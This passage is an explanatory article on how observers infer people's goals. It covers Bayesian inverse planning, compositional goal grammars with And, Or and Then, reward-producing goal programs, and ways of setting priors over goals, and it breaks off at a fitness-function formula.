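# Prior assumptions about compositional goals, and how inferring intentions can scale

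## Inferring a goal from what someone does

Goal inference is working out what an agent wants from its actions, its words or both. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists study how, and computer scientists try to build the same ability into robots and software assistants, which have to guess what a person wants before they can help. In the standard account, which comes from probability theory, an observer starts with a view of which goals are likely and combines it with how well each goal would explain what the person did. This works well when there are few possible goals, but people can build new goals out of simpler ones more or less without limit. Even so, observers often guess right after a few seconds.

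### Bayes' rule for goals

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who leaves the couch and heads for the kitchen. Plausible goals quickly come to mind, such as getting something to eat or making tea, and one more observation, such as the friend opening the fridge, can favour one of them.

A goal, in the simplest sense, is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about, such as a cup of tea on the table. The hypothesis space is the set of all goals that the observer could in principle consider. Each goal in it has a prior, which is the probability the observer gives it before seeing the present evidence. The likelihood of a goal is how probable the observed actions would be if that goal were the true one. The posterior is the probability of the goal once the observer has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects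 them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the observer considers three goals: a snack, tea, and a headache tablet. The friend opens the drawer by the sink, which holds the tablets and some cutlery. Someone who wanted a tablet would very probably open that drawer, while someone who wanted a snack or tea might open it one time in five.

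| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Tea | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Tablet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The tablet has more than tripled in probability, but the snack is still the best guess. An observer who started with equal priors would have put the tablet first on the same evidence, with a probability of 0.69. The snack was twice as probable as tea before the drawer opened and still is, because opening the drawer is equally likely under either goal. The observer's preference for the snack over tea therefore comes entirely from the prior. When an observer has seen only a few actions, much of any goal inference comes from the prior in this way.

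### Where the likelihoods come from

The numbers in the likelihood column were stipulated, but a real observer needs a way to produce them, including for kitchens they have never seen. They could learn from a large record of past behaviour how often people with each goal take each action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, instead assumed that observers have a general model of how agents plan, in which an agent tends to choose an efficient way to reach its goal in a given situation. Inverse planning uses this model in reverse to infer which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

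"Tends to" needs a number. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier version of the same work, wrote the rule as follows:

P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q, the value of the action, is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action, so lower-cost routes have higher values. The exponential makes better actions much more probable than worse ones without ruling the worse ones out. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the agent takes its best action.

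Imagine an agent with two ways to its goal, one of which costs a single unit more than the other. With β at 0 the agent picks at random. At 0.5 it takes the cheaper way about 62% of the time, at 2 about 88%, and at 5 more than 99%. The parameter therefore also decides how much an observer can learn from one step. If β is high, a single move away from the direct route to the fridge is strong evidence that the friend does not want the fridge. If β is low, the same move could easily be a wobble, and the observer should wait for more. Over a whole sequence the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, so weak hints in the same direction build up. (β has no meaning apart from the units of cost. A value of 2 in one task says nothing about a value of 2 in another, unless both tasks measure cost in the same way.)

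Infants seem to expect others to act efficiently. Csibra and Gergely describe the basic experiment in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until the scene was familiar. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, even though they had not seen the straight path before. Longer looking is the usual sign of surprise in such studies. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues had argued from the original study, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), that one-year-olds already judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal.

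Later studies found similar expectations in younger infants. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports that 20 six-month-olds who saw an agent clear a low barrier looked for about 16 seconds at a needlessly high jump and 11 seconds at a suitably low one. A replication over video calls with 27 somewhat older infants gave about 20 and 14 seconds. Liu and colleagues (2019) found a similar preference in three-month-olds watching a person reach for an object, provided that the object changed on contact. Some expectations about goals are harder to detect. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-olds on simple animations seen from above. The infants were surprised when a previously efficient agent took a roundabout path, but they showed no reliable surprise in a task that tested whether they tied a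 goal to one particular agent.

### The maze experiments

Looking times are too coarse to test an exponential rule. The 2009 experiments used adults, who could give graded judgments, and a setting simple enough to compute the exact posterior.

Sixteen people from MIT's subject pool watched animations of a dot moving through a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The cover story was that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The grid contained a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway along the path, and participants chose the most likely goal, then rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The 99 animations differed in the path, the stopping point, the position of C and whether the wall had a gap.

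When the wall was solid, an alien walking around it could equally well have been going to A or B, and people rated the two goals about the same. When the wall had a gap, people took the same path as evidence against B, since an alien going to B would have cut through. As inverse planning predicts, participants judged the path against the alternatives the alien had passed up.

Baker and colleagues compared four models. All of them use the exponential rule, and they differ in the goals that an agent can have:

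- M1 gives the agent one goal, which never changes.
- M2 lets the agent switch goals after any step, with some fixed probability.
- M3 lets the agent have a subgoal, a place it means to pass through on the way to its final goal.
- H is a simple heuristic: the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards. Mathematically it is M2 with a change of goal allowed at every step.

Two more experiments distinguished between these models. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path, then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single visible goal up to four times, from various starting points. They then judged whether it wouldia take a direct route from a new starting point or detour through a possible subgoal. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, cross-validated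 so that extra parameters alone don't give a model an advantage.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal now | Experiment 2: goal earlier | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column alone is weaker evidence for inverse planning than 0.97 suggests, because the crude heuristic reaches 0.96. All the models give similar answers for most of the animations. The heuristic fails in a few cases where the wall has a gap and the latest steps point equally to A and B, because it ignores the earlier path. People remembered that path, and still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had earlier gone around the wall.

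The third experiment is the most informative about goals. M1 always predicts the direct route. M2 and H treat each past detour as a change of mind, so they predict more changes of mind in future. Only M3 can represent an alien that regularly stops somewhere on its way. Its predictions track how people became more confident about the stop as they saw the alien pass through the same square from different starting points. Large detours were also better evidence than small ones because they are less likely to be due to chance.

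Allowing subgoals risks overfitting. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that a chain of subgoals can be made to follow an observed path as closely as one likes. If someone's walk home bends slightly past a market, perhaps they meant to stop there, and perhaps they also meant to touch each lamp post along the way. Likelihood alone would favour the explanation with more subgoals. The prior counters this by giving complicated goals less probability, so adding a subgoal is justified only if it explains a good deal of the behaviour.

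Too limited a set of goals causes a different problem because the model has to treat some purposeful actions as noise. In the first experiment, M1 fitted people's judgments best with β at 0.5, while M2 and M3 did best at 2.0 and 2.5, even though the aliens and paths were the same. M1 can only explain a detour as noise, so it needs a lower β, which means a noisier agent. An observer who does not consider the right kind of goal will likewise tend to conclude that the other person is being erratic.

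The results come from small samples drawn from one university's pool, and the correlations are with averaged ratings, which may hide differences between individuals. No single model fitted best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting β for the winning model moved from 2.0 to 0.5 to 5.0. To explain why the best model changed, Baker and colleagues suggest that observers choose a kind of goal as well as a particular goal. They calculated which model best explained the aliens' movements in each experiment, without using the participants' judgments, and each time it was the model that also fitted the participants best. This explanation is reasonable but post hoc. They also acknowledge that people may be unusually good at interpreting movement in two dimensions. The experiments are strong evidence that people can do something close to inverse planning, but much weaker evidence about how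 people would cope outside a maze.

### When nobody supplies the list

Participants in the first two experiments didn't have to think of a goal, because the candidates were three letters on the screen. In the third, M3 allowed an unmarked stop on any square, but the grid had only 136 squares. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that computational models of human goal inference had generally assumed "a small and fixed set of possible goals" and represented how people weigh them. For example, in earlier versions of a task where observers guess the word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, the experimenters supplied between 5 and 20 possible words.

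An assistant that takes requests from people has no such list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) calls the space of potential goals in many everyday settings "effectively unbounded", and treats the set of goals as unknown to the robot and possibly infinite. The person may also not have settled on a goal yet. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a shopping assistant to buy cake ingredients. As they talk, the request becomes a vanilla cake for 12, then one with no dairy, and later the shopper names particular brands. Nobody else, and perhaps not even the shopper, could have listed the final goal at the start. Yet the usual formal model of such help, the assistance game, assumes that the objective is fixed and that the set of possible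 objectives is known beforehand. In this model, a helper and a person share an objective that only the person knows.

Bayes' rule cannot recover a goal that is missing from the set, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the headache tablet is left out of the kitchen example, the priors for snack and tea become 0.67 and 0.33, and the posteriors after the drawer opens are the same. The observer therefore learns nothing from the most informative action in the example. The only sign of the mistake is that the action was rather improbable under both remaining goals, and an observer who assumes a low β will attribute that to noise. A longer list makes such gaps rarer but takes longer to check, and no finite list can contain every goal that people can form by joining simpler ones with "and", "or" and "then".

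## Goals built from simpler parts

A compositional goal combines simpler goals with connectives such as "and", "or" and "then". Researchers have tried describing these goals with a goal grammar, a set of rules that generates every compositional goal from a few basic parts. An observer can't list every possible goal, but with a grammar they can construct a candidate goal when they need it. Similarly, anyone who knows the words of English and the rules for combining them can understand a sentence they have never heard before, though nobody could list every English sentence.

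### Why a destination is not enough

The aliens in the maze experiments were always heading for a place, or for a place with a stop on the way. Many ordinary goals aren't this simple. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, give the example of Bob, who wants breakfast. He could eat at the café near his house, go to a coffee shop further away, or cook at home. If he cooks, he may have to go to the grocery store first. There he needs both coffee and milk, which he can pick up in either order. Once he has eaten, none of these places appeals to him for breakfast until the next day.

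An observer who can represent the goal "eat at the café, or buy ingredients and then cook" can use it to explain why Bob is at the café on Monday and in the grocery store on Tuesday. If goals were just places, the observer would have to conclude that Bob wanted something different each day. Lange and Kording (2025) make a related point about hunger in *Causality in the human niche*. Eating satisfies hunger, largely regardless of what or where the person eats, so the goal corresponds to a great many states of the world.

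Very young infants consider more than one kind of goal. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, showed three-month-olds a person who reached either for the same object wherever it was, or for the same place whatever was there. The infants learned to attribute an object goal in the first case and a place goal in the second. They inferred neither goal when the person's movements were passive.

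Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, usually represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. This is more flexible than a single destination, since many situations can have a high reward. But the standard kind, a Markov reward function, depends only on the present situation, not on how the agent got there. Suppose someone wants to post a letter and then have coffee. They should be rewarded for reaching the café only if they have already been to the postbox, but their location doesn't show whether they have. A programmer can fix this by adding "letter posted" to the description of the situation, but would have to do the same for every past event that might matter.

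David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that the difficulty is general. In some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly to reducing every goal to a reward function, which they think is insufficient both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own.

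### A grammar with three connectives

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues start from simple goals, such as arriving at a particular place, and combine them with three connectives. In their grammar, a goal is any of the following:

- a single place or object, such as A
- Or(goal, goal), which either part satisfies
- Then(goal, goal), which requires both parts in that order
- And(goal, goal), which requires both parts in either order

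Each slot accepts any goal, including one that already contains connectives, so the rules can apply to their own output. For example, Then(Or(Tea, And(Coffee, Milk)), Scone) is the goal of someone who wants either tea or both coffee and milk, and then a scone.

The number of possible goals grows quickly as expressions get longer. An expression that mentions *n* places has *n* − 1 connectives. With three places and three connectives to choose from, each mention and each connective has three options. Expressions with three or more mentions can also be bracketed in more than one way, so "(A or B) then C" is a different goal from "A or (B then C)".

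| Places mentioned | Bracketings | Choices of place | Choices of connective | Written expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 9 | 486 |
| 4 | 5 | 81 | 27 | 10,935 |

A fifth mention brings the number to 275,562, still with only three places on the map.

These counts are of written expressions, some of which express the same goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) recommend separating the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have similar meanings, but the second may be easier to plan with, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. In the grammar, "A or B" means the same as "B or A", "A and B" the same as "B and A", and "A or A" is just "A". The 27 expressions with two places have 18 different meanings,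 three of which are single places that the first row already counts. Removing duplicates slows the growth, but even with "then" as the only connective, every additional place triples the number of distinct goals.

The connectives also don't always mean what they mean in English. *Compositional desires as compositional programs* (Velez-Ginorio, 2021), a master's thesis, turns the grammar into a small programming language called Act and defines And(x, y) as shorthand for Or(Then(x, y), Then(y, x)). This works well for two places. But it requires the agent to finish one side before starting the other, so "(A and B) and C" allows the agent to visit A, B, C in that order, but not A, C, B. Someone who wants bread and milk, and also some stamps, presumably wouldn't mind buying the stamps in between. An observer who uses the grammar as it stands would wrongly rule out that goal after seeing the stamps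 bought second, though a different definition of "and" could allow this order.

### Desires, intentions and actions

If a goal can be satisfied in several ways, knowing the goal is not enough to predict what the agent will do. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels. A desire is the whole compositional goal. An intention is one ordered way to satisfy it. An action is a movement the agent makes to carry out the intention.

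The desire for tea, or coffee and milk, followed by a scone has three intentions:

1. tea, scone
2. coffee, milk, scone
3. milk, coffee, scone

The model assumes that the agent compares these intentions by utility, which is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of getting to each item in turn. The agent then chooses by the exponential rule from the maze models, in which the probability of an intention is proportional to exp(U / τ), where U is its utility and τ is the inverse of the rationality parameter β. Since all three intentions earn the same reward, the agent will usually choose the one with the lowest cost. If the coffee is at the far end of the map, an observer who sees the agent take tea learns little about whether coffee would also have been acceptable.

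The agent then carries out the chosen intention as efficiently as it can, again with some allowance for error. To get the likelihood of a desire, the observer adds up the ways in which it could have produced the actions:

P(actions | desire) = sum over intentions of P(actions | intention) × P(intention | desire)

The middle level is necessary because routes, unlike goals, do not combine neatly. In the thesis, Velez-Ginorio describes a square room in which the agent starts at the bottom left, with one object at the top left and another at the top right. If the agent wants only the second object, it heads across the room. If it wants the first and then the second, it goes up one wall and along the next. Joining the routes to each object cannot produce this path, because the route to the second object depends on where the agent sets off. The intentions can be joined as a list of two, "first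 object" followed by "second object".

Abel and Ho make the same argument with a rat that wants a big piece of cheese. In one situation it also wants a small blue piece on the way, and in another a small pink piece. Averaging the best routes for the two situations might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three pieces, the rat has to combine the goals before planning a route.

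### What the order of two visits reveals

Suppose an agent visits A and then C, which are equally close to where it started. An observer considers two possible goals, "A then C" and "A and C". Both expressions have the same length, so a prior that simply favours short expressions, like the one in this model, gives them equal weight.

An agent that desires "A then C" has only one possible intention, so it would certainly plan to visit A first. An agent that desires "A and C" has two equally efficient intentions, so it would plan to visit A first only half the time. Once the agent has settled on going to A and then C, its exact route is equally probable under both desires, so the route doesn't affect the comparison. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of "A then C".

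If the agent does the same thing the next day, the observer multiplies the likelihoods for the two days, and the ratio becomes 1 to 0.25, or 4 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "A then C" would rise from 67% after the first day to 80% after the second. This calculation is right only if the agent makes a fresh choice each morning. If people with no real preference tend to repeat what they did yesterday, the second day is much weaker evidence.

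The factor of 2 also depends on the two orders having the same cost. If going to A first saves one unit of cost and β is 2, an agent that wants both in any order ("A and C") will go to A first about 88% of the time, so seeing it do so favours "A then C" by only 1.14 to 1. Seeing it go to C first, despite the extra cost, would favour "C then A" over "A and C" by more than 8 to 1. People reason like this about errands. Someone who passes the bakery on the way to the bank and stops there first may not care about the order, but someone who walks past the bakery, goes to the bank and then comes back probably needed cash before going to the bakery.

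Roboticists have used a simpler version of the idea. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) describes how robots can learn what counts as doing a task correctly, such as setting a dinner table, by inferring a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) explains that each candidate formula joins a number of clauses with "and". Some clauses must hold throughout, some must come true eventually and others put events in order. A formula with *N* clauses has 2 to the power of *N* possible combinations of true and false, and the method treats these as equally likely. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the more restrictive one therefore has the higher likelihood, and each additional clause doubles it. The method doesn't need to work out how much effort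 the demonstrator's alternatives would have taken. But as a result, an order the demonstrator chose purely for convenience counts as much as one they went out of their way to follow.

### How well the grammar model predicts people's judgments

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested their model on 33 people in the US recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 19 pictures of an agent's path around a map with three possible destinations. Eight pictures showed a single day and 11 showed two days. To generate the paths, the researchers started with all the efficient routes, then removed rotated or mirrored duplicates and pairs of days that no rational agent with a constant desire would produce.

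For each picture, participants rated the three desires to which the model assigned the highest probability, translated into English, from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely"). Two coders who had not seen the original expressions translated the English back and recovered the right expression every time.

The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.92. The researchers compared the model with a version that has the same grammar and preference for short expressions but ignores how the agent chooses among intentions. This version assigns a desire a likelihood of 1 if the actions satisfy it and 0 if they don't, and its correlation was 0.80.

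The picture in which the agent visits A and then C shows why the simpler version does worse. The three options, "A then C", "A and C" and "(A or B) then C", all fit the path. The simpler version can only rank them by length, so the first two tie. Participants preferred "A then C", which the full model also ranks first, and put the longest option last. When the agent made the same trip on two days, participants became more confident that the order mattered. The full model's predictions shifted in the same way, while the simpler version's did not change.

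The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.009 to 0.18, so the true advantage could be tiny. The thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment, again with 33 people and 19 pictures, but gives correlations of 0.91 and 0.71. It also describes a different way of choosing the options, in which the researchers pooled the top three desires from both models and kept the three with the highest probability.

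Two further experiments in the thesis, with 30 participants each, found much larger gaps. In one, participants had to judge from part of a path, before the agent reached its last destination. The full model's correlation was 0.96, against 0.50 for a rival that took almost no account of the effort different routes required. That rival is a weak comparison, because an incomplete route was the main evidence. In the other experiment, participants watched an agent look after a factory and inferred the maintenance procedure instead of a desire. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.06, which suggests that people can use the same kind of reasoning to learn how something works.

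These comparisons are good evidence that people consider the other ways the agent could have satisfied a desire. They are only indirect evidence that people represent desires with And, Or and Then, because every model compared uses the same grammar. Participants also didn't have to come up with a desire themselves. A person who thought that the agent wanted A and merely passed C on the way home had no way to say so. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues acknowledge that their connectives may not be the ones people use, and that others such as "if", "any" and "not" probably matter as well.

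### Goals that keep score

A desire in this grammar is either satisfied or not, but many goals can be met to different degrees. Games make this explicit by awarding points. A goal program represents a goal as a small program that scores a record of behaviour. The idea comes from *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), which collected games that people had invented and translated them into such programs.

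Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, applied the idea to a two-dimensional launching game similar to Angry Birds. The player sets the power and angle of a single shot, which launches a ball among bins, conveyor belts, magnets, portals and other objects. Participants tried out each of five levels, then invented a goal for it, described the goal in words and decided how many points each part was worth. They then recorded and scored at least six attempts at their own goal. After excluding 20 people who made no real attempt to follow the instructions, the researchers had 394 goals.

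One participant's goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in a grey basket and a bonus of 2 for breaking a box. Another gave 5 points for getting the ball over the conveyor belts without touching a portal and 10 for landing it in the top bin, but took off 5 for hitting the portal. Under the second goal, a shot scores 5 if it clears the conveyors without touching the portal but misses the bin, or if it hits the portal but still lands in the bin.

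To write these goals down, the researchers used a domain-specific language, which is a small programming language designed for one kind of task. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. They explain that such languages restrict what a programmer can write, and in return make programs for the intended task shorter, faster and less prone to mistakes. (Chandra and colleagues propose that people's whole understanding of other minds works like a language of this kind, with "knows", "wants" and "thinks" among its basic terms.)

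In the launching game, each condition in a goal program uses one of three operators to specify when something has to be true.

| Operator | What it checks | Example from the two goals |
|---|---|---|
| once | The condition is true at some moment in the flight | A box breaks |
| at-end | The condition is true when everything has come to rest | The ball is in the basket |
| then | Several conditions are true one after another | The ball passes over the conveyors without hitting the portal |

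A separate scoring part counts how often the shot meets each condition and combines the counts with arithmetic. It can count a condition at most once, once for each different object, or every time it occurs. The difference between "once" and "at-end" would be hard to express in a grammar of destinations, because a ball that bounces out of the basket still reached it.

A language model drafted a program from each participant's description. The researchers checked the drafts and corrected them where necessary, partly by comparing each program's scores with the scores participants had given their own shots. They don't claim that people think in the language's basic terms.

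Goals with more conditions, and therefore longer programs, tended to have a wider range of possible scores (correlation 0.50) and a slightly higher proportion of shots that scored something (correlation 0.22). The researchers think that people often add conditions to create bonuses and minor objectives. In many of these games, a longer description therefore does not mean a more demanding goal.

### From six shots to a goal

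Davidson and colleagues then tried to work backwards from the shots to the goal. They used the 354 goals that had at least six recorded attempts and more than one attempt with a non-zero score. The method receives the shots that a participant made and a short list of goals for the same level, one of which is the participant's own. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each goal on the list, simulate every possible shot. There are 100 levels of power and 360 angles, which makes 36,000 shots.
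2. Run the goal program on each simulated shot to get its score, and put the scores on a common scale.
3. Blur the resulting map of scores slightly, so that a shot gets some credit if it is very close to a successful one.
4. Turn the blurred scores into probabilities with the same kind of exponential rule.
5. Look up the probabilities of the shots that the participant made, add their logarithms and choose the goal with the highest total.

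The third step, blurring, allows for imprecise human aim. A small change in angle can turn a perfect shot into a miss, so without blurring the method would count many near misses as evidence against the right goal.

Davidson and colleagues tested the method on lists of two to eight goals, using 200 random lists of each length for every version of every level. They report accuracy "substantially above chance" throughout. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two goals and 12.5% with eight. With four goals, the method was more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing in all ten versions of the levels, although some were clearly harder than others. They call the method a proof of concept that is far from perfect.

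Its predictions of individual shots leave a lot of room for improvement. For goals the researchers had kept out of the fitting, the average log-probability of a shot was −9.609. A random choice among 36,000 shots would give about −10.49, so the method made participants' actual shots only about 2.4 times as probable as they would be under random choice. This may be partly because the method assumes that people try for the best score on every attempt, whereas participants often missed and some may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes.

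The study shows that goal programs contain enough information to identify a goal better than chance. But participants weren't asked to watch the shots and guess the goal, so the study leaves open whether people make the same inferences or mistakes.

Having a list of candidates made the problem much easier. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) does without one, using language models in an evolutionary search that recovers a reward function, written as code, from expert demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues name this kind of open-ended program synthesis as a next step for their own work, together with a prior learned from the goals people invented. Their current method has no such prior, so it treats every goal on the list as equally likely before the first shot. This does little harm with eight goals that people thought of. But treating all possible programs as equally likely would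 lead to the same overfitting as long chains of subgoals in the maze, because some elaborate program will usually give the highest scores to almost exactly the six shots the participant happened to make.

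## Which goals count as likely before any evidence

An observer who can build any goal from a grammar has to decide how probable each one is at the start. The probabilities can't all be equal, because a grammar generates infinitely many goals, and giving each the same positive probability, however small, would make the total exceed 1. The observer can instead favour goals that are short to describe, goals that people often have, or goals that resemble ones people have come up with. The observer can also use separate priors for a population, a group and one person.

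### Shorter goals

A simple length prior halves a goal's probability for each added part:

P(goal) ∝ 2^(−n)

Here n is the number of places the goal mentions. The observer might consider three explanations for why the person's walk home bends slightly past a market.

| Goal | Parts | Prior | Likelihood of the route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Market, then home | 2 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
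| Market, then a lamp post, then home | 3 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The longest goal explains the route best, and with equal priors it would be the most probable, at 50%. Under the length prior, an added part is worth including only if it makes the route more than twice as probable. Adding the market does this, but adding the lamp post makes the route only 1.25 times as probable.

Halving an expression's weight for each mention of a place works for a short list but not for a whole grammar. In the grammar with three places and three connectives, the 3 expressions that mention one place have a total weight of 1.5, the 27 that mention two have 6.75 and the 486 that mention three have 60.75. These totals keep rising as expressions get longer, so their sum grows without limit. The number of expressions eventually grows about 36-fold with each added mention, so each mention has to reduce the weight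 by at least about that factor.

A probabilistic grammar does this automatically. For example, a coin toss could decide how to fill each slot in a goal. Heads fills the slot with one of the three places, chosen at random. Tails fills it with one of the three connectives, also chosen at random, which opens two new slots. The probability of "A" is then 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the probability of "A then B" is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216, which is 36 times smaller.

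Whether simpler hypotheses deserve this advantage is disputed. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reject Daniel Herrmann's argument that learning theory would equally support a preference for complex hypotheses. But they present the preference for simplicity as a practical basis for algorithms rather than as a proof that simple hypotheses are more often true. Goals give a further reason for caution, because players of the launching game often added conditions to create bonuses, and a steep length penalty would count against goals like these.

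### Short in which vocabulary?

When each extra part halves a goal's probability, "tea, then scone", which has two parts, is twice as probable as "coffee and milk, then scone", which has three. If the grammar also has a basic word "latte", meaning coffee and milk, both goals have two parts and are equally probable, even though people's preferences are the same.

Choosing the grammar's vocabulary means making an assumption about what people want, and this can change a goal's prior probability enormously. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* mentions Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of a supermarket's car park. If there were 100 spaces and the grammar could combine goals only with "and", this goal would have 100 parts, and the length prior would make it about 6 × 10^29 times less probable than parking in one particular space. If the grammar also had the word "every",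 the goal would be among the shortest in the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of anything in two programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Enough evidence will outweigh any constant, which limits the damage the choice of language can do. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, so three or four observed actions may not be enough.

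People's vocabularies of concepts seem to grow as they learn. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023) asked participants to work out how a "magic egg" changes the length of a stick. The true rule multiplies the stick's length by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtracts the number of spots. Some participants saw three examples that involved only stripes, then three that involved both features. Others saw the same two sets in the opposite order. By the end, everyone could see all six examples, but 37.8% of those who started with the stripes-only examples stated the true rule, compared with 6% of the others.

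In Zhao and colleagues' model, a learner stores a useful rule and then treats it as a new basic word, which makes it possible to learn longer rules. A further comparison supports this model. It used examples that fit two equally complex rules, one that multiplies first and one that subtracts first. When participants saw the multiplication examples first, 25.4% gave the multiply-first rule, compared with 8.7% when they saw those examples second. These are rules about objects, so the evidence about goals is indirect. If goals work the same way, two observers could watch the same actions and reach different conclusions because they had previously watched different people.

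### Goals people often have

An observer with a record of past goals can simply count them. If a goal occurred c times among N, its prior is c/N. This permanently rules out every goal that has not come up yet. The usual remedy is to mix the counts with a grammar prior:

P(goal) = (c + α × P₀(goal)) / (N + α)

P₀ is the grammar prior, and α is the number of observations it counts for. Suppose someone had coffee with milk at 12 of their last 20 breakfasts, P₀ for that goal is 0.02, and α is 5. The prior is then (12 + 5 × 0.02) / (20 + 5), or 0.48. A goal with the same P₀ that has never come up gets a prior of 0.004, which evidence can still raise.

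Counting goals is hard because nobody observes them directly. For goals that are English words, as in the task with lettered blocks, an observer can use word counts from books. For most other goals, the observer has to rely on what people said they wanted or what an earlier observer inferred, and mistakes in those inferences become part of the next prior.

The same formula can be applied in layers. For one person's goals, the observer replaces P₀ with the prior for a group that the person belongs to:

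P(goal | person) = (c + α × P(goal | group)) / (N + α)

Here c and N count only this person's goals. The group's prior is calculated the same way from the group's counts, with the population as its fallback. Suppose 30% of drinks in the population are tea, but 28 of the 40 drinks observed in one office were tea. If the population rate has the weight of 10 observations, the office's prior for tea is (28 + 3) / 50, or 0.62. This is also the observer's starting estimate for a new colleague. If α is 5, the estimate falls to 0.31 after the colleague has had five drinks without choosing tea, and to 0.12 after 20. With a much larger α, the observer would keep expecting tea long after the colleague had shown no interest in it, which is one way to stereotype someone.

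### Flattening and sharpening a prior

Tempering changes how strongly a prior favours its leading goals without changing their order. The observer raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_new(goal) ∝ P(goal)^a

A power below 1 flattens the distribution, and a power above 1 sharpens it. The table applies this to the kitchen example, in which the friend opens the drawer that holds the headache tablets. Each cell gives the probability before and after the drawer opens.

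| Goal | Power 0.5 | Power 1 (unchanged) | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 0.47 → 0.28 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Tea | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Tablet | 0.19 → 0.52 | 0.10 → 0.33 | 0.02 → 0.09 |

With the same evidence, flattening the prior makes the tablet the best guess, while sharpening it makes the snack four times as probable as any other goal. An observer might flatten a prior because the counts behind it come from other people or another time of day. Tempering a length prior changes how much each added part reduces a goal's probability, so raising the prior to the power of 2 turns halving into quartering, but tempering cannot make a goal possible if its prior is zero.

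### A model learned from invented games

Length and frequency do not reflect what a goal is about. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes a model that does. The researchers placed online participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. After exclusions, they had 98 games, which they translated into goal programs by hand.

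The games reflect a good deal of common sense. Participants mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls. The researchers counted 126 structures across all the programs, where a structure is a template such as "the player holds some object at some moment". The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half appeared only once. Counting occurrences would therefore work well for a handful of structures but give little guidance about the rest.

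The researchers instead learned a fitness function, which scores how human-like a program is:

f(goal) = θ · φ(goal)

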